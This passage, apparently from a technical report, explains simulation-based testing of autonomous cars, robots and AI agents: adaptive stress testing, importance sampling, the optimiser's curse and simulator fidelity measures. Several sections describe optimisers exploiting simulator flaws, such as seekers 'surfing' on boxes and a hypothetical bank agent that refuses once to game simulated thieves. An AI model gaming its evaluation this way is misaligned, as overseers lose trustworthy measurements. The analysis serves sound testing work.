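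*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The adversary found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers passed to the development team. They also searched for cases in which ACAS X did worse than TCAS, the older system, and the results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X. Their adversary explored a branching tree of possible disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree with a neural network, which found failures that were more likely to occur and took less time to find them.

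### More kinds of failure

An engineer learns little more from a hundred crashes with the same cause than from one. INDAGO, a search tool from 2024, uses a surrogate model to look for scenarios in which a learned controller is likely to fail. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) extended it into INDAGO-Nexus, which maximises both the predicted chance of failure and the distance between a new scenario and those already selected. The surrogate is trained on records of the controller's own training, including where it failed. This requires no extra simulation, though the finished controller may have overcome some of those weaknesses.

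Bartlett and colleagues tested a parking controller, a self-driving car and a walking humanoid robot, all in simulation, and ran each search 50 times. They grouped failures by the path the car took or the way the robot fell, and counted each group as one kind. In the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 10 failures of seven kinds, whereas the older tool, INDAGO, found a median of 14.5 failures of five kinds. Counting only failures would therefore have favoured INDAGO. With the self-driving car, INDAGO-Nexus found 5.5 kinds compared with INDAGO's three, and reached its first failure in a third of the time.

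Searching for varied failures didn't help with the humanoid. Both tools typically found one kind of failure, but INDAGO found two failures in total and INDAGO-Nexus found one. The results for the car also varied widely between searches. The number of kinds of failure that INDAGO-Nexus found had an interquartile range of six, which is larger than the median, so a team should run such a search several times before it concludes that few kinds of failure exist.

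### Could the crash happen?

The most common objection to adversarial testing is that the adversary can cause failures that aren't the fault of the system under test. A simulated car, for example, can swerve into the car under test from half a metre away. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) therefore check every crash against rules based on ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated vehicles. A crash counts as *valid* only if the other car left enough room when it began its manoeuvre and did not accelerate into the back of the car under test.

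When the other car is in front, the required distance is

d = v²/(2b) − u²/(2b) + 0.2v + 5,

where v is the speed of the car under test, u is the speed of the other car, and b is the braking rate of both, which the researchers set at 5 m/s². The first two terms are the difference between the cars' stopping distances. The third allows 0.2 seconds for a reaction, and the last is a margin of five metres. If the other car cuts in at 20 m/s ahead of a car doing 25 m/s, it must leave 32.5 metres. At a gap of 25 metres the crash would be the adversary's fault, but at 35 metres it would be valid.

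Dynasto searches in two stages. An adversary controlling another car first learns to cause valid crashes by changing lane, speeding up or slowing down. A genetic search then replays its successful moves from different starting positions, lanes and speeds, while the car under test continues to react. Humeniuk and colleagues tested Dynasto on two learned controllers in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator, with one other car on a two-lane road. Each method could use up to 4,000 test runs. Dynasto found 60–70% more valid failures than the learned adversary alone, which did better than random moves and a genetic search that fixed the other car's moves in advance. An older adversary that was rewarded for every crash, valid or not, did worse than that genetic search.

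Each controller's roughly 200 distinct failures fell into about 12 patterns. Many were plain mistakes, such as changing lane into a car alongside or failing to brake when the car ahead slowed. The rules had therefore directed the search towards faults an engineer could fix.

But a scenario counts as "valid" here if the collision is avoidable, even if the scenario is unrealistic. When both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the formula requires a gap of only 10 metres, or 0.4 seconds. An automated car with fast reactions should cope with that, but most people would call the other driver reckless. The rules also don't account for how often anyone drives like this.

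A search can also start from crashes that happened. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) used a language model to turn official US reports of crashes involving automated vehicles into simulated scenarios. Of 2,295 crashes, 235 had a readable description and involved only movements that their simulator could easily reproduce. They grouped these crashes and built 20 scenarios, some of which exposed failures. The scenarios are based on real events, but the language model simplified the reports, replaced details the simulator couldn't handle and adjusted the scenarios to bring the vehicles closer together. This method also leaves out dangers that have not yet caused a recorded crash.

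Testers can combine these approaches by starting with a situation from crash records, ruling out unavoidable collisions and giving priority to likely disturbances. An implausible crash may still be worth investigating if it exposes a programming error that would also matter in ordinary traffic. Testers need physical tests to find out whether a plausible crash would also happen with a real car.

### Cheap and detailed simulators together

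Instead of a surrogate, testers can use a simpler simulator for some of the runs. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested two driving systems that researchers also use in real cars, each with a detailed simulator and a simpler one that takes less compute. For Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator was CARLA, with simulated laser sensors and realistic physics. The other gave the system the exact position of every obstacle and used a much simpler model of the car's movement. For FrenetiX, which plans a car's path, the detailed simulator was BeamNG.tech and the simpler one was the two-dimensional CommonRoad.

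Sorokin and colleagues first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators of a pair. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, almost always because the system passed in both. Most disagreements were failures that the faster, less detailed simulator had missed. They then trained a model to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators would agree. During the search, SimFusion uses the faster simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and the detailed one otherwise. Predicting agreement is easier than a surrogate's task, because the model doesn't have to learn how the car will behave.

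The table gives the average number of failures per search over six searches, counting only failures confirmed in the detailed simulator. For each scenario, all methods had the same amount of time, between 2.5 and 6 hours.

| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Detailed simulator with a surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (Autoware Mini) | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
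| Car cutting in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Motorway lane change (FrenetiX) | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate method, with 31% fewer detailed runs than the detailed-only search. Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took another 7.4 hours. Spreading that time over six searches raises SimFusion's average time per failure found from 44 to 62 seconds, which is still less than the surrogate method's 99 seconds.

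Sorokin and colleagues attribute these gains to predicting when the simulators will agree, but their control experiment suggests that this explains only part of them. SimFusion's advantage over choosing between the simulators at random was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. The FrenetiX figure implies that random choice would have found about 36 failures per search, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone. Much of the benefit apparently comes from simply including a simulator that needs less computation.

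The researchers also reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator, this time in the detailed one. In the detailed simulator, 20% failed for the pedestrian scenario and 16% for FrenetiX. A search can tolerate missing these failures because it still finds many others. But a developer who treated passes in the simpler simulator as evidence of safety would wrongly judge some scenarios safe.

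### When identical runs disagree

Some simulators give different results when testers run the same scenario twice. Programmers call such tests *flaky*. The cause may be the order in which a computer handles parallel tasks, or random numbers that the testers don't control. Critics object that a crash in such a test may be caused by the simulator rather than the system being tested. Flakiness also distorts the search, which keeps the scenarios with the most extreme scores and so tends to collect ones that scored that way by chance.

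Testers usually deal with inconsistent simulation results by rerunning the scenario. Sorokin and colleagues did this in the detailed simulators, and their preliminary experiments showed little flakiness. That is reassuring for their four simulators, but reruns triggered by inconsistency can't catch a scenario that ran only once and happened to pass. If a scenario causes a crash in 30% of runs, a single run will miss the crash 70% of the time. Five runs have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of revealing it at least once. Testers should therefore also rerun some scenarios that passed, especially those that passed narrowly, and report the share of runs that failed.

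If a random seed controls the simulator's randomness, testers can make the seed part of the scenario. The adversary in *Adaptive Stress Testing* controls the aircraft simulator through its seeds, so it can replay a failure without access to the simulator's internal state. But fixing the seed shouldn't hide variation in the system being tested, such as a language model giving different answers to the same request.

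### Why a found failure is not a failure rate

The search with decision trees produced 1,045 distinct scenarios, of which 731 were failures. Because the search deliberately sought failures, this 70% share is not an estimate of how often the emergency brake fails. The most likely failure found by adaptive stress testing doesn't give the overall failure rate either. It might have a probability of one in a billion, while thousands of slightly less likely failures add up to a much larger risk.

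To measure a rate directly, testers can draw n scenarios at the frequencies with which they occur in deployment and count the failures. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the result, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

Estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes enough runs to expect about 100 failures. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, that means 10 million runs, which would take one computer nearly 23 years at 1.2 minutes per run. Showing only that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 runs without a failure.

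*Importance sampling* reduces the number by testing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x in deployment and q(x) its probability in the test. Let I(x) be 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

p = Σ I(x) f(x) = Σ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x).

The second sum is the average of I(x) f(x)/q(x) when testers draw scenarios from q. They can therefore estimate p from n test runs as

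p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with weights w(x) = f(x)/q(x).

The estimate is right on average as long as the test gives some chance to every failure that can occur in deployment.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly in 1 of every 1,000 drives, and the car hits 1 in 100 of these people and nobody else. The failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If testers include a sudden step in half their runs, each such run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 20,000 runs they will see about 100 collisions, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/20,000, or 1 in 100,000. This gives the same 10% error with one five-hundredth of the runs.

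The method becomes unreliable when the test seldom includes something that causes failures in deployment. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) [Σ I(x) f(x)²/q(x) − p²],

which grows very large if q is tiny where f is not. Say the car also hits every cyclist who runs a red light, which happens in 1 of every 100,000 drives. The true failure rate is now 2 in 100,000. If the testers' scenarios include such a cyclist only once in 10 million runs, that run has a weight of 100. About 499 out of 500 campaigns of 20,000 runs will never include the cyclist, and will report half the true rate with a reassuringly small margin of error. The remaining one will report about 250 times the true rate because of a single crash.

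Long scenarios make this worse, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at each step gives a weight of nearly 14,000, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. A few runs can then determine the whole estimate, so testers should check how much of it comes from the largest weights. Drawing a tenth of the runs from f itself keeps every weight at or below 10. This prevents the large overestimate, but the runs would still rarely include the cyclist.

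A search like the ones above is more likely to find that cyclist, and testers can then make such cyclists more common in q. They have to draw new scenarios from q rather than reweight the search's results, because a genetic search doesn't draw its scenarios independently from a known distribution. They also need f, which has to come from observations of real traffic. As with the share of thieves among the bank's customers, more simulations can't correct a wrong assumption about f.

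## Why do systems tuned in a simulator score lower outside it?

A bank that tests many versions of its card agent in a simulator and keeps the one with the highest score should expect that version to score lower in service. The winning version was probably lucky in its tests. Errors in the simulator also make some versions look better than they are, and the search tends to pick those versions. Running more simulations reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct the simulator's errors.

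### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the bank runs 20 versions through 100 simulated conversations each, and every version has a true success rate of 70%. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points, so some versions will score above 70% by chance. On average, the highest of 20 independent scores is about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top version will score about 78.6%, which is 8.6 points above its true rate. When the bank retests that version, its score will fall to about 70%.

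The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006 and showed that it also occurs when some versions are better than others. Let s(v) be the score of version v and t(v) its true success rate, and assume that each score is right on average. If w is the version with the highest score and b is the version that is truly best, then

s(w) ≥ s(b) and t(w) ≤ t(b), so s(w) − t(w) ≥ s(b) − t(b).

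The left side of the last inequality is how much too high the winner's score is. The right side is the error in b's score, which averages zero because the test results don't affect which version is truly best. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, unless the best version is certain to win.

The bank should usually still choose the winner, because part of its lead may be real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that part. If the true success rates and the random errors both follow bell curves, with standard deviations d and e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average version is

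d²/(d² + e²).

If the true rates of the 20 versions also vary by 4.6 points, the winner will appear about 12 points better than the average version but will really be about 6 points better. Late in a search, when the remaining versions are nearly alike, almost all of the winner's lead is luck.

Testing each version in four times as many conversations halves the error. The error grows slowly with the number of versions. The highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good versions would score about 15 points too high after 100 conversations each. These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent. If all versions face the same 100 scenarios, an easy set raises every score together without affecting which version wins.

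### When the simulator favours the wrong version

A simulated score has three parts:

score = true success rate + simulator's error for this version + random error.

If the simulator's error were the same for every version, it would not change the ranking. Suppose instead that the error varies across the 20 equally good versions with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The table shows how many points too high the winner would score on average.

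| Conversations per version | Random error only | Random error and simulator error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 8.6 |

With 10,000 conversations per version, the bank would have a precise measurement of the wrong quantity.

The table also assumes that the simulator's errors affect versions' scores at random. Many optimisers build new versions from those that scored well, so they move towards versions whose scores the errors raise. Suppose simulated thieves give up after one refusal, while honest customers always ask again. An agent that refuses every first request and grants every second one would stop all the thieves and serve all the honest customers in the simulator, but in service it would give a card to any thief who asked twice. Few developers would design such an agent, and the simulator's error might barely change the scores of ordinary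 versions, but an optimiser that can alter the rules for refusals may well find this agent.

In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained simulated players at hide-and-seek in a world with ramps and movable boxes, and the seekers learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator's physics. After hundreds of millions of rounds, they began climbing onto a box and "surfing" on it to the hiders' shelter. Players moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed this even when they were standing on a box and holding it, so player and box slid along together, which is impossible with a real box. The flaw had no visible effect until the players had learned enough to use it.

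Errors in a surrogate model can also mislead optimisers. In *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), optimisers and AI agents searched for aircraft wings with a high ratio of lift to drag. A surrogate could score a wing in about a second, while the timed runs of the full airflow simulation averaged 30.4 processor-core hours. The surrogate had learned only from wings for which the full simulation had worked, and it often predicted high scores for unusual shapes on which the full simulation was unreliable. Of 6,629 requests for a full simulation, 4,009 returned no score. A failed simulation leaves the surrogate's high score unconfirmed, but it doesn't prove that the wing would perform badly.

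Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which wings would fail, and measured how often each classifier rated a failing wing as riskier than a working one. Random guessing would score 50%. The classifiers scored 65–71% on wings from the original dataset, but between 41% and 75% on wings that the optimisers proposed. A developer who checks a simulator only on ordinary versions of a system may therefore learn little about the simulator's accuracy on tuned ones, so it is better to include some of the versions that the search rated highest.

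### Fronts that look too good

With several objectives, the search picks the version that scores best for each compromise between them, and any of those scores may be high by luck. Suppose the 20 versions are equally secure and equally helpful, and the bank measures the two qualities with independent random errors. On average, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6 versions, will appear on the Pareto front. One will look especially secure and another especially helpful, so a manager could end up weighing a trade-off that doesn't exist. The measured front also tends to show better scores than the true one. A version that belongs on the true front can be missing from the measured one because random errors make another version appear better on every objective.

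Safety limits have the same weakness. Say the bank accepts a harm rate of at most 1%, and all 20 versions have a true rate of 2%. In 100 tests, each version has about a 40% chance of causing no more than one harm. So about eight versions will seem to meet the limit, and the search will choose among them by cost or speed.

An error in the simulator can distort a front even more. The agent that refuses everyone once would score perfectly on both security and service in the simulator, so it would dominate every version that scored lower on either. The bank would see a front with a single point and might conclude that it no longer had to choose between the two goals.

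### What happened when researchers retested the winners

Hu and Tang's experiments show the effect of chance almost by itself, because the tuning and final test questions came from the same datasets. Small language models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages by purpose, and solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang then tested the result on 600 new questions, and ran each search eight times.

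When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On the bank messages, the average reported gain from searches with 16 questions was 12.5 points, but accuracy on new messages fell by 0.6 points, a change within the margin of error.

Tuning can improve a system even when its score is inflated. On question classification, the smaller of the two models gained 13.7 points on new questions after tuning with 16 validation questions, and 24.2 points with 256. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, the method that rewrites prompts after reading transcripts. With 16 validation questions, its gain on question classification was 38.8 points by its own score, but the real gain was 19.2. A larger validation set made GEPA's scores far more accurate but did not clearly improve its prompts. Each evaluation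 used more of the budget, so GEPA could try fewer versions.

Gains were much less reliable when the starting instructions were already good. In four planned runs on each of the two tasks, a newer model's reported gains with 16 questions averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points, but its accuracy on new questions changed by −2.2 and 0 points.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger kind of tuning, in which language models improved an agent's *harness*, meaning its prompts, tools, memory and control code. The models could read detailed records of runs on one set of tasks but saw only the overall score on a second, the validation set. They never saw the test set, on which the researchers scored the version each model submitted. In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score (71%), the submitted version's test score was lower than the best validation score from the search.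 One would expect about half if selection had no effect and the two sets were equally hard.

Ursekar and colleagues do not attribute this to overfitting alone, because a harder test set would produce the same pattern. The best validation score may also have come from a version the model didn't submit. Scoring the starting harness on both sets would help separate these explanations. The improvements were mostly real, since on average every combination of model and coding software beat the starting harness on all four groups of tasks.

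These gains were also smaller when the starting point was better. On questions for general assistants, the models closed 31% of the gap to a perfect score when they began with a harness that couldn't answer any of them, but only 2% when they began with a good one. Together with Hu and Tang's results, this suggests that developers should be most sceptical of a reported gain when the system was already good.

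Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tuned an agent on 12 hard command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark and then added ten new tasks. The optimiser GEPA raised the success rate on the first 12 from 62.5% to 70.8%, but on all 22 its agent scored 54.5%, below the untuned agent's 56.8%. With two trials per task, that difference is one trial out of 44. The scores imply that the tuned agent passed 7 of the 20 trials on new tasks and the untuned agent passed 10, which is still weak evidence of harm. The prompt is stronger evidence of overfitting, because it grew from five lines to 103 and the new text was arranged as lessons about individual tasks.

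### Two studies that found small losses

Wei, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing*, developed MOAR, which searches for accurate, cheap ways to process documents. For each of six kinds of work, MOAR could make 40 evaluations on a sample of 40 documents. The researchers then ran the Pareto-optimal methods it found on 100 new documents. Accuracy was only 4.7 points lower than on the sample, averaged over the six kinds of work.

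That average combines very different results. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points for legal contracts but fell by 9.1 for medical notes and 9.7 for company sustainability reports. For a collection of declassified articles, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on average, but the changes for individual versions had a standard deviation of 25.6 points. A developer who picked one version from that front could have badly misjudged its accuracy.

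The average may be small partly because MOAR's versions differed a great deal. On three of the six kinds of work, its best version was at least 1.3 times as accurate as the best result from changing only the language model. When real differences are this large, luck accounts for less of the best version's lead.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested for a different loss, which occurs when a prompt optimiser returns a worse prompt than the best one it found. The prompts were for recognising toxic comments in six languages, and each was scored by its accuracy in its worst language. In 12 searches, the best candidate on the test data beat the returned prompt by 2.1 points on average, but that candidate had also been picked using noisy scores. When they picked the best candidate on one half of the data and compared it with the returned prompt on the other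 half, its estimated advantage fell to −0.1 points, with a margin of error that rules out a loss above 1.1 points.

The optimisers had therefore lost very little by choosing on noisy scores, because the candidates were about equally good. The chosen candidate's score can still be badly inflated. In the example of 20 equal versions, the bank loses nothing by picking the version that scored highest by luck, but it expects a success rate of 78.6% and gets 70%.

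The same study shows how to compare a gain with what chance would produce. On another set of comments, the best of 36 prompts raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 1.9 points. Marchenko and Somov resampled the test data and estimated that the best of 36 prompts would show a gain of 2.7 points even if none were truly better than the original.

Four other gains, from toxicity detection and a reading task, looked real on the model used for tuning. The researchers then tried the same prompts on two other models that were about as accurate. None of the gains held, and three of the eight results were significant losses. Luck in the first test would make a gain shrink towards zero on a retest, but wouldn't turn it into a significant loss. The prompts had probably adapted to the first model's particular mistakes. An agent tuned against a single simulated customer could adapt to that customer's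 quirks in the same way.

### Fresh tests and stricter rules

The simplest way to correct for chance is to test the winner on scenarios that weren't used to choose it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the budget for a search with 16 questions. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, and measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

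Fresh scenarios are useful only until the bank begins to tune the agent on them, which happens if it dislikes the result, changes the agent and tests it on the same scenarios again. New scenarios from the same simulator also contain the same errors. If the simulated thieves still give up after one refusal, the agent that refuses everyone once will pass again.

Retesting a few finalists takes fewer conversations than testing every version thoroughly. The bank could run the best five of its 20 versions through 400 new conversations each, raising the total from 2,000 to 4,000. If the five are equally good, the second-round winner's score will still be about 2.7 points too high. Spreading the same 2,000 extra conversations over all 20 versions would leave the winner's score about 6 points too high. The bank can remove the remaining bias by testing the winner once more by itself.

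Another approach is to make it harder for a new version to replace the current one. Hu and Tang tried several such *acceptance rules*. One required a statistically significant improvement, and another required choosing a version on half the questions and confirming it on the other half. Over whole searches, none did better than accepting any version with a higher score. On question classification, the significance test rejected so many useful changes that it lost 7.4 points of real improvement with one model and 12.3 with the other. Accepting any higher score may already be stricter than it looks, because if the current version's score on a fixed set of questions is partly luck, a new version has to beat that lucky score on the same questions.

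Wang and colleagues favour a rule that rejects any change that makes the agent fail tasks it could already do. Their company's optimiser, RELAI-VCL, uses this rule. After tuning on the first 12 of 22 tasks, it scored 72.7% on all 22, compared with 54.5% for GEPA. But RELAI-VCL could also change the agent's code and tools, while the version of GEPA in that comparison could change only the agent's prompts, so the rule may not explain the difference. A rule this strict also needs repeated trials, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on each of 12 tasks has a 72% chance of failing at least one of them in a single round, even if nobody has changed it.

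### Making simulator errors harder to exploit

Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during tuning, addresses errors that more tests would leave in place. Let S(θ, ξ) be the score of a version θ under simulator settings ξ, such as the friction of a floor or the persistence of a thief. Ordinary tuning maximises S(θ, ξ₀) for one fixed choice ξ₀. Domain randomisation maximises

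E[S(θ, ξ)],

the average over many settings. If simulated thieves make anywhere from one to forty attempts, the agent that refuses everyone once will let many of them through, and the optimiser will discard it.

OpenAI used this method in 2018 to train a robot hand to turn a block to requested positions, varying properties such as friction, mass and sensor noise in the simulation. On the real hand, the resulting controller managed a median of 13 rotations in a row. The median was zero for a controller trained without any variation. Adding the variation increased the simulated experience needed for training from about three years to about a hundred.

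Wide variation can also make a system too cautious. An agent tuned to cope with extremely persistent thieves may turn away honest customers who forget a password. And developers can vary only the conditions they think of. Changing the weight of the boxes in hide-and-seek would probably not have stopped the seekers from surfing on them.

In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), the roboticists Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux argued that the controllers with the best simulated scores often depend on physics that the simulator models badly, so high scores and agreement with reality are conflicting goals. They therefore made expected agreement with reality a second objective, alongside performance in simulation. During the search, they occasionally ran a controller on the real robot and measured how far its behaviour differed from the simulation. A surrogate model used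 these measurements to predict the difference for controllers that had not been run on the robot. SimFusion makes a similar prediction about its two simulators.

The method found controllers that worked well on a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one, with about ten physical trials for each. A robot that stands still may match its simulation perfectly, so agreement alone is not enough, and the developer still has to choose a compromise from the front. The bank could do the same by having staff act as customers with a few selected versions of the agent, then giving lower priority to versions similar to those whose simulated results differed most from the results with staff.

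Training a surrogate model to predict how closely a version's simulated results will agree with its results outside the simulator requires a safe way to run unfinished versions there, and a measure of agreement that reflects what matters. Ten trials give the surrogate little data, so its predictions will be wrong for some versions, and the optimiser will tend to select those whose predicted agreement is too high.

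## How often does a simulated pass fail in the physical world?

How often a simulated pass fails in the physical world depends on what counts as a failure and when someone checks. In 240 matched tests of smart lights, every test passed in simulation. In a real home, 0%, 8%, 18% or 100% failed, depending on how the researchers defined success. No general rate exists, but developers can measure one for a particular system, requirement and place by running the same scenarios in both settings.

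### Verdicts, scores and rankings

Suppose a carmaker runs 1,000 scenarios for an emergency brake in a simulator and then repeats all of them on a test track.

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 940 | 30 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 20 |

*Verdict agreement* is the share of scenarios in which both settings give the same result, here 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. The *false-clearance rate* is the chance of a real failure given a simulated pass:

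P(real failure | simulated pass) = 30/970 ≈ 3.1%.

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines both measures this way. It counts trials with a failed sensor or missing evidence separately, so that gaps in the records are never mistaken for agreement.

High agreement is easy to reach when failures are rare. A program that marked every scenario as a pass, without simulating anything, would match the track results 95% of the time. The carmaker's simulator matches them only slightly more often, and it missed 30 of the 50 real failures.

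The false-clearance rate also changes with the system under test. Suppose the carmaker improves the brake so that it fails in 5 scenarios on the track instead of 50, and the simulator still misses 60% of failures. About 3 of roughly 990 simulated passes are false, a rate of 0.3%. The rate has fallen by nine-tenths, although the simulator is no better at detecting failures. A rate measured on one version therefore doesn't apply to the next.

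Developers choosing between versions usually compare success rates instead of single pass-or-fail results. The table shows four versions of a robot's control software and two imaginary simulators.

| Version | Real success rate | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 56% |
| B | 60% | 92% | 55% |
| C | 70% | 94% | 76% |
| D | 80% | 96% | 75% |

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect rising line. Simulator X has a correlation of 1 with reality and ranks all four versions correctly, but it overstates every success rate by 16 to 40 percentage points. If the requirement is 90% success, all four versions pass in Simulator X but fail in reality. Simulator Y is never wrong by more than six points, but it wrongly ranks A above B and C above D, and its correlation is only 0.87. The developer should use Simulator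 X to pick a version and Simulator Y to estimate how well it will work.

Robotics researchers often add a measure called *mean maximum rank violation*, which gives more weight to ranking mistakes between versions that really differ. With real success rates R₁ to Rₙ, it is

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · wrong(i, j),

where wrong(i, j) is 1 if the simulator puts versions i and j in the wrong order and 0 if it doesn't. Simulator X scores 0. Simulator Y scores 0.10, because each pair it swaps really differs by ten points.

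### Robots in generated video

Many of the newest test environments for robots are *world models*, which learn from recordings to predict what will happen next. Given the current camera images and the robot's next movements, a video world model generates the images those movements would produce. Developers don't have to program the shape and weight of each object, which is slow for soft things like cloth. But the model's physics is learned, so it can be wrong in ways nobody chose.

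In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted the video generator Veo to a two-armed robot with four cameras. They compared eight versions of a *policy*, the program that chooses the robot's movements, on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each test began with images of a real scene. The policy then reacted to generated images for eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. The team ran more than 1,600 real trials as a check, including later ones with changed scenes.

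Veo ranked the policies accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt the best policy most. Extra toys on the table did little harm, a coloured cloth in the background did more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up did the most. Across these conditions, the correlation between predicted and real results was 0.86. With unfamiliar objects, every policy did so badly that it was hard to tell them apart.

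The team also looked for dangerous behaviour by adding hazards to the generated scenes, and reproduced some of it on the real robot. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because Veo may be unable to generate the event that would cause harm.

Other world models err in the opposite direction. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on three tasks in two world models, and both models made the tasks easier than they really were. Five real attempts per policy and task are too few to measure the size of that bias. Still, because world models can be too strict or too lenient, a developer cannot apply one standard correction to results from generated video.

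*ProWorld* (2026) explains how a world model may inflate scores by generating a successful interaction where a real one would fail, for example by showing a cup in the gripper when a real gripper would have missed it. The researchers therefore added failed interactions from a conventional simulator to the model's training data. In closed-loop tests of three policies on four tasks, success rates in the model had a correlation of 0.95 with real success rates.

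The highest correlation among these studies is 0.983, in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compared six policies on 90 matched sessions each. The rank violation was only 0.002. However, with only six policies, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.85 to 0.998 by the usual approximation. The world model also received each policy's whole sequence of actions along with the first image, so the policy apparently had no chance to react to mistakes in the video, which makes the test closer to a replay than to a closed-loop test.

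A correlation between average rates is also weak evidence that individual verdicts are right. If a robot succeeds in half its real sessions and the model predicts 50%, the average is correct, but the model could be wrong about every session.

Agreement also depends on which policies the researchers compare. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video. Optimisers tend to produce such policies. Settings that save computing time can also affect the ranking. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies in five world models, with only two computing steps per prediction. Some of the models still ranked the policies correctly, but others no longer did.

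### A curve instead of an average

An average error can hide a few scenarios in which the simulator is badly wrong. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) estimates how the error varies across scenarios. The method needs only the simulator's outputs and some real results for the same scenarios.

The difficulty is that real trials are usually few. Say a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 real attempts at one task, and the simulator predicts a success rate of 90%. The measured error is 10 points. But 16 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so the error could be as large as 34 points. The method uses that cautious figure. For scenario j, with simulated result qⱼ and a confidence set Cⱼ for the true real result, it is

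Δⱼ = the largest L(u, qⱼ) for any u in Cⱼ,

where L is whatever measure of error the developer cares about.

The next step is to sort the scenarios by their cautious errors. The value that 90% of them stay below is the 90% point on the curve, or the 0.9 *quantile*. This needs one correction, because some confidence sets will miss the true value. Suppose they contain it 87% of the time. Of the 10% of scenarios with the largest true errors, about 87% will then have a cautious error at least as large as the true one. So about 8.7% of all cautious errors lie at or above the level the developer is looking for, and she should read the curve at 91.3% instead of 90%. In general, for a target share τ and average coverage γ, the place to read it is

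γτ + (1 − γ).

Lin and colleagues tried this on language models that imitated people answering 235 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. They collected 200 answers per question from each of four models and compared them with up to 500 human answers. GPT-4o had the most stable curve, followed closely by GPT-5 mini. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 were much further off on their worst questions. All four did better than random answers on more than 80% of the questions, but none handled the most difficult ones well, which a product team looking only at the average would have missed.

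The guarantee is weaker than it may appear from the curve. With 235 questions, the strict version requires a further adjustment and still loses about 10.5 percentage points, which lowers a nominal 90% to about 79.5%. The curve was also far too pessimistic with 50 human answers per question, but much tighter with 500.

The method also needs more than one real trial per scenario. If a robot tries each of 100 tasks once and fails 50 times, it may have an even chance of success on every task, or it may always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. With only one trial per task, we can't tell which. The method assumes that new scenarios come from the same mix as the old ones, and Lin and colleagues have not yet extended it to simulators whose state changes over time, which include most driving and robot simulators.

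### One light switch and four verdicts

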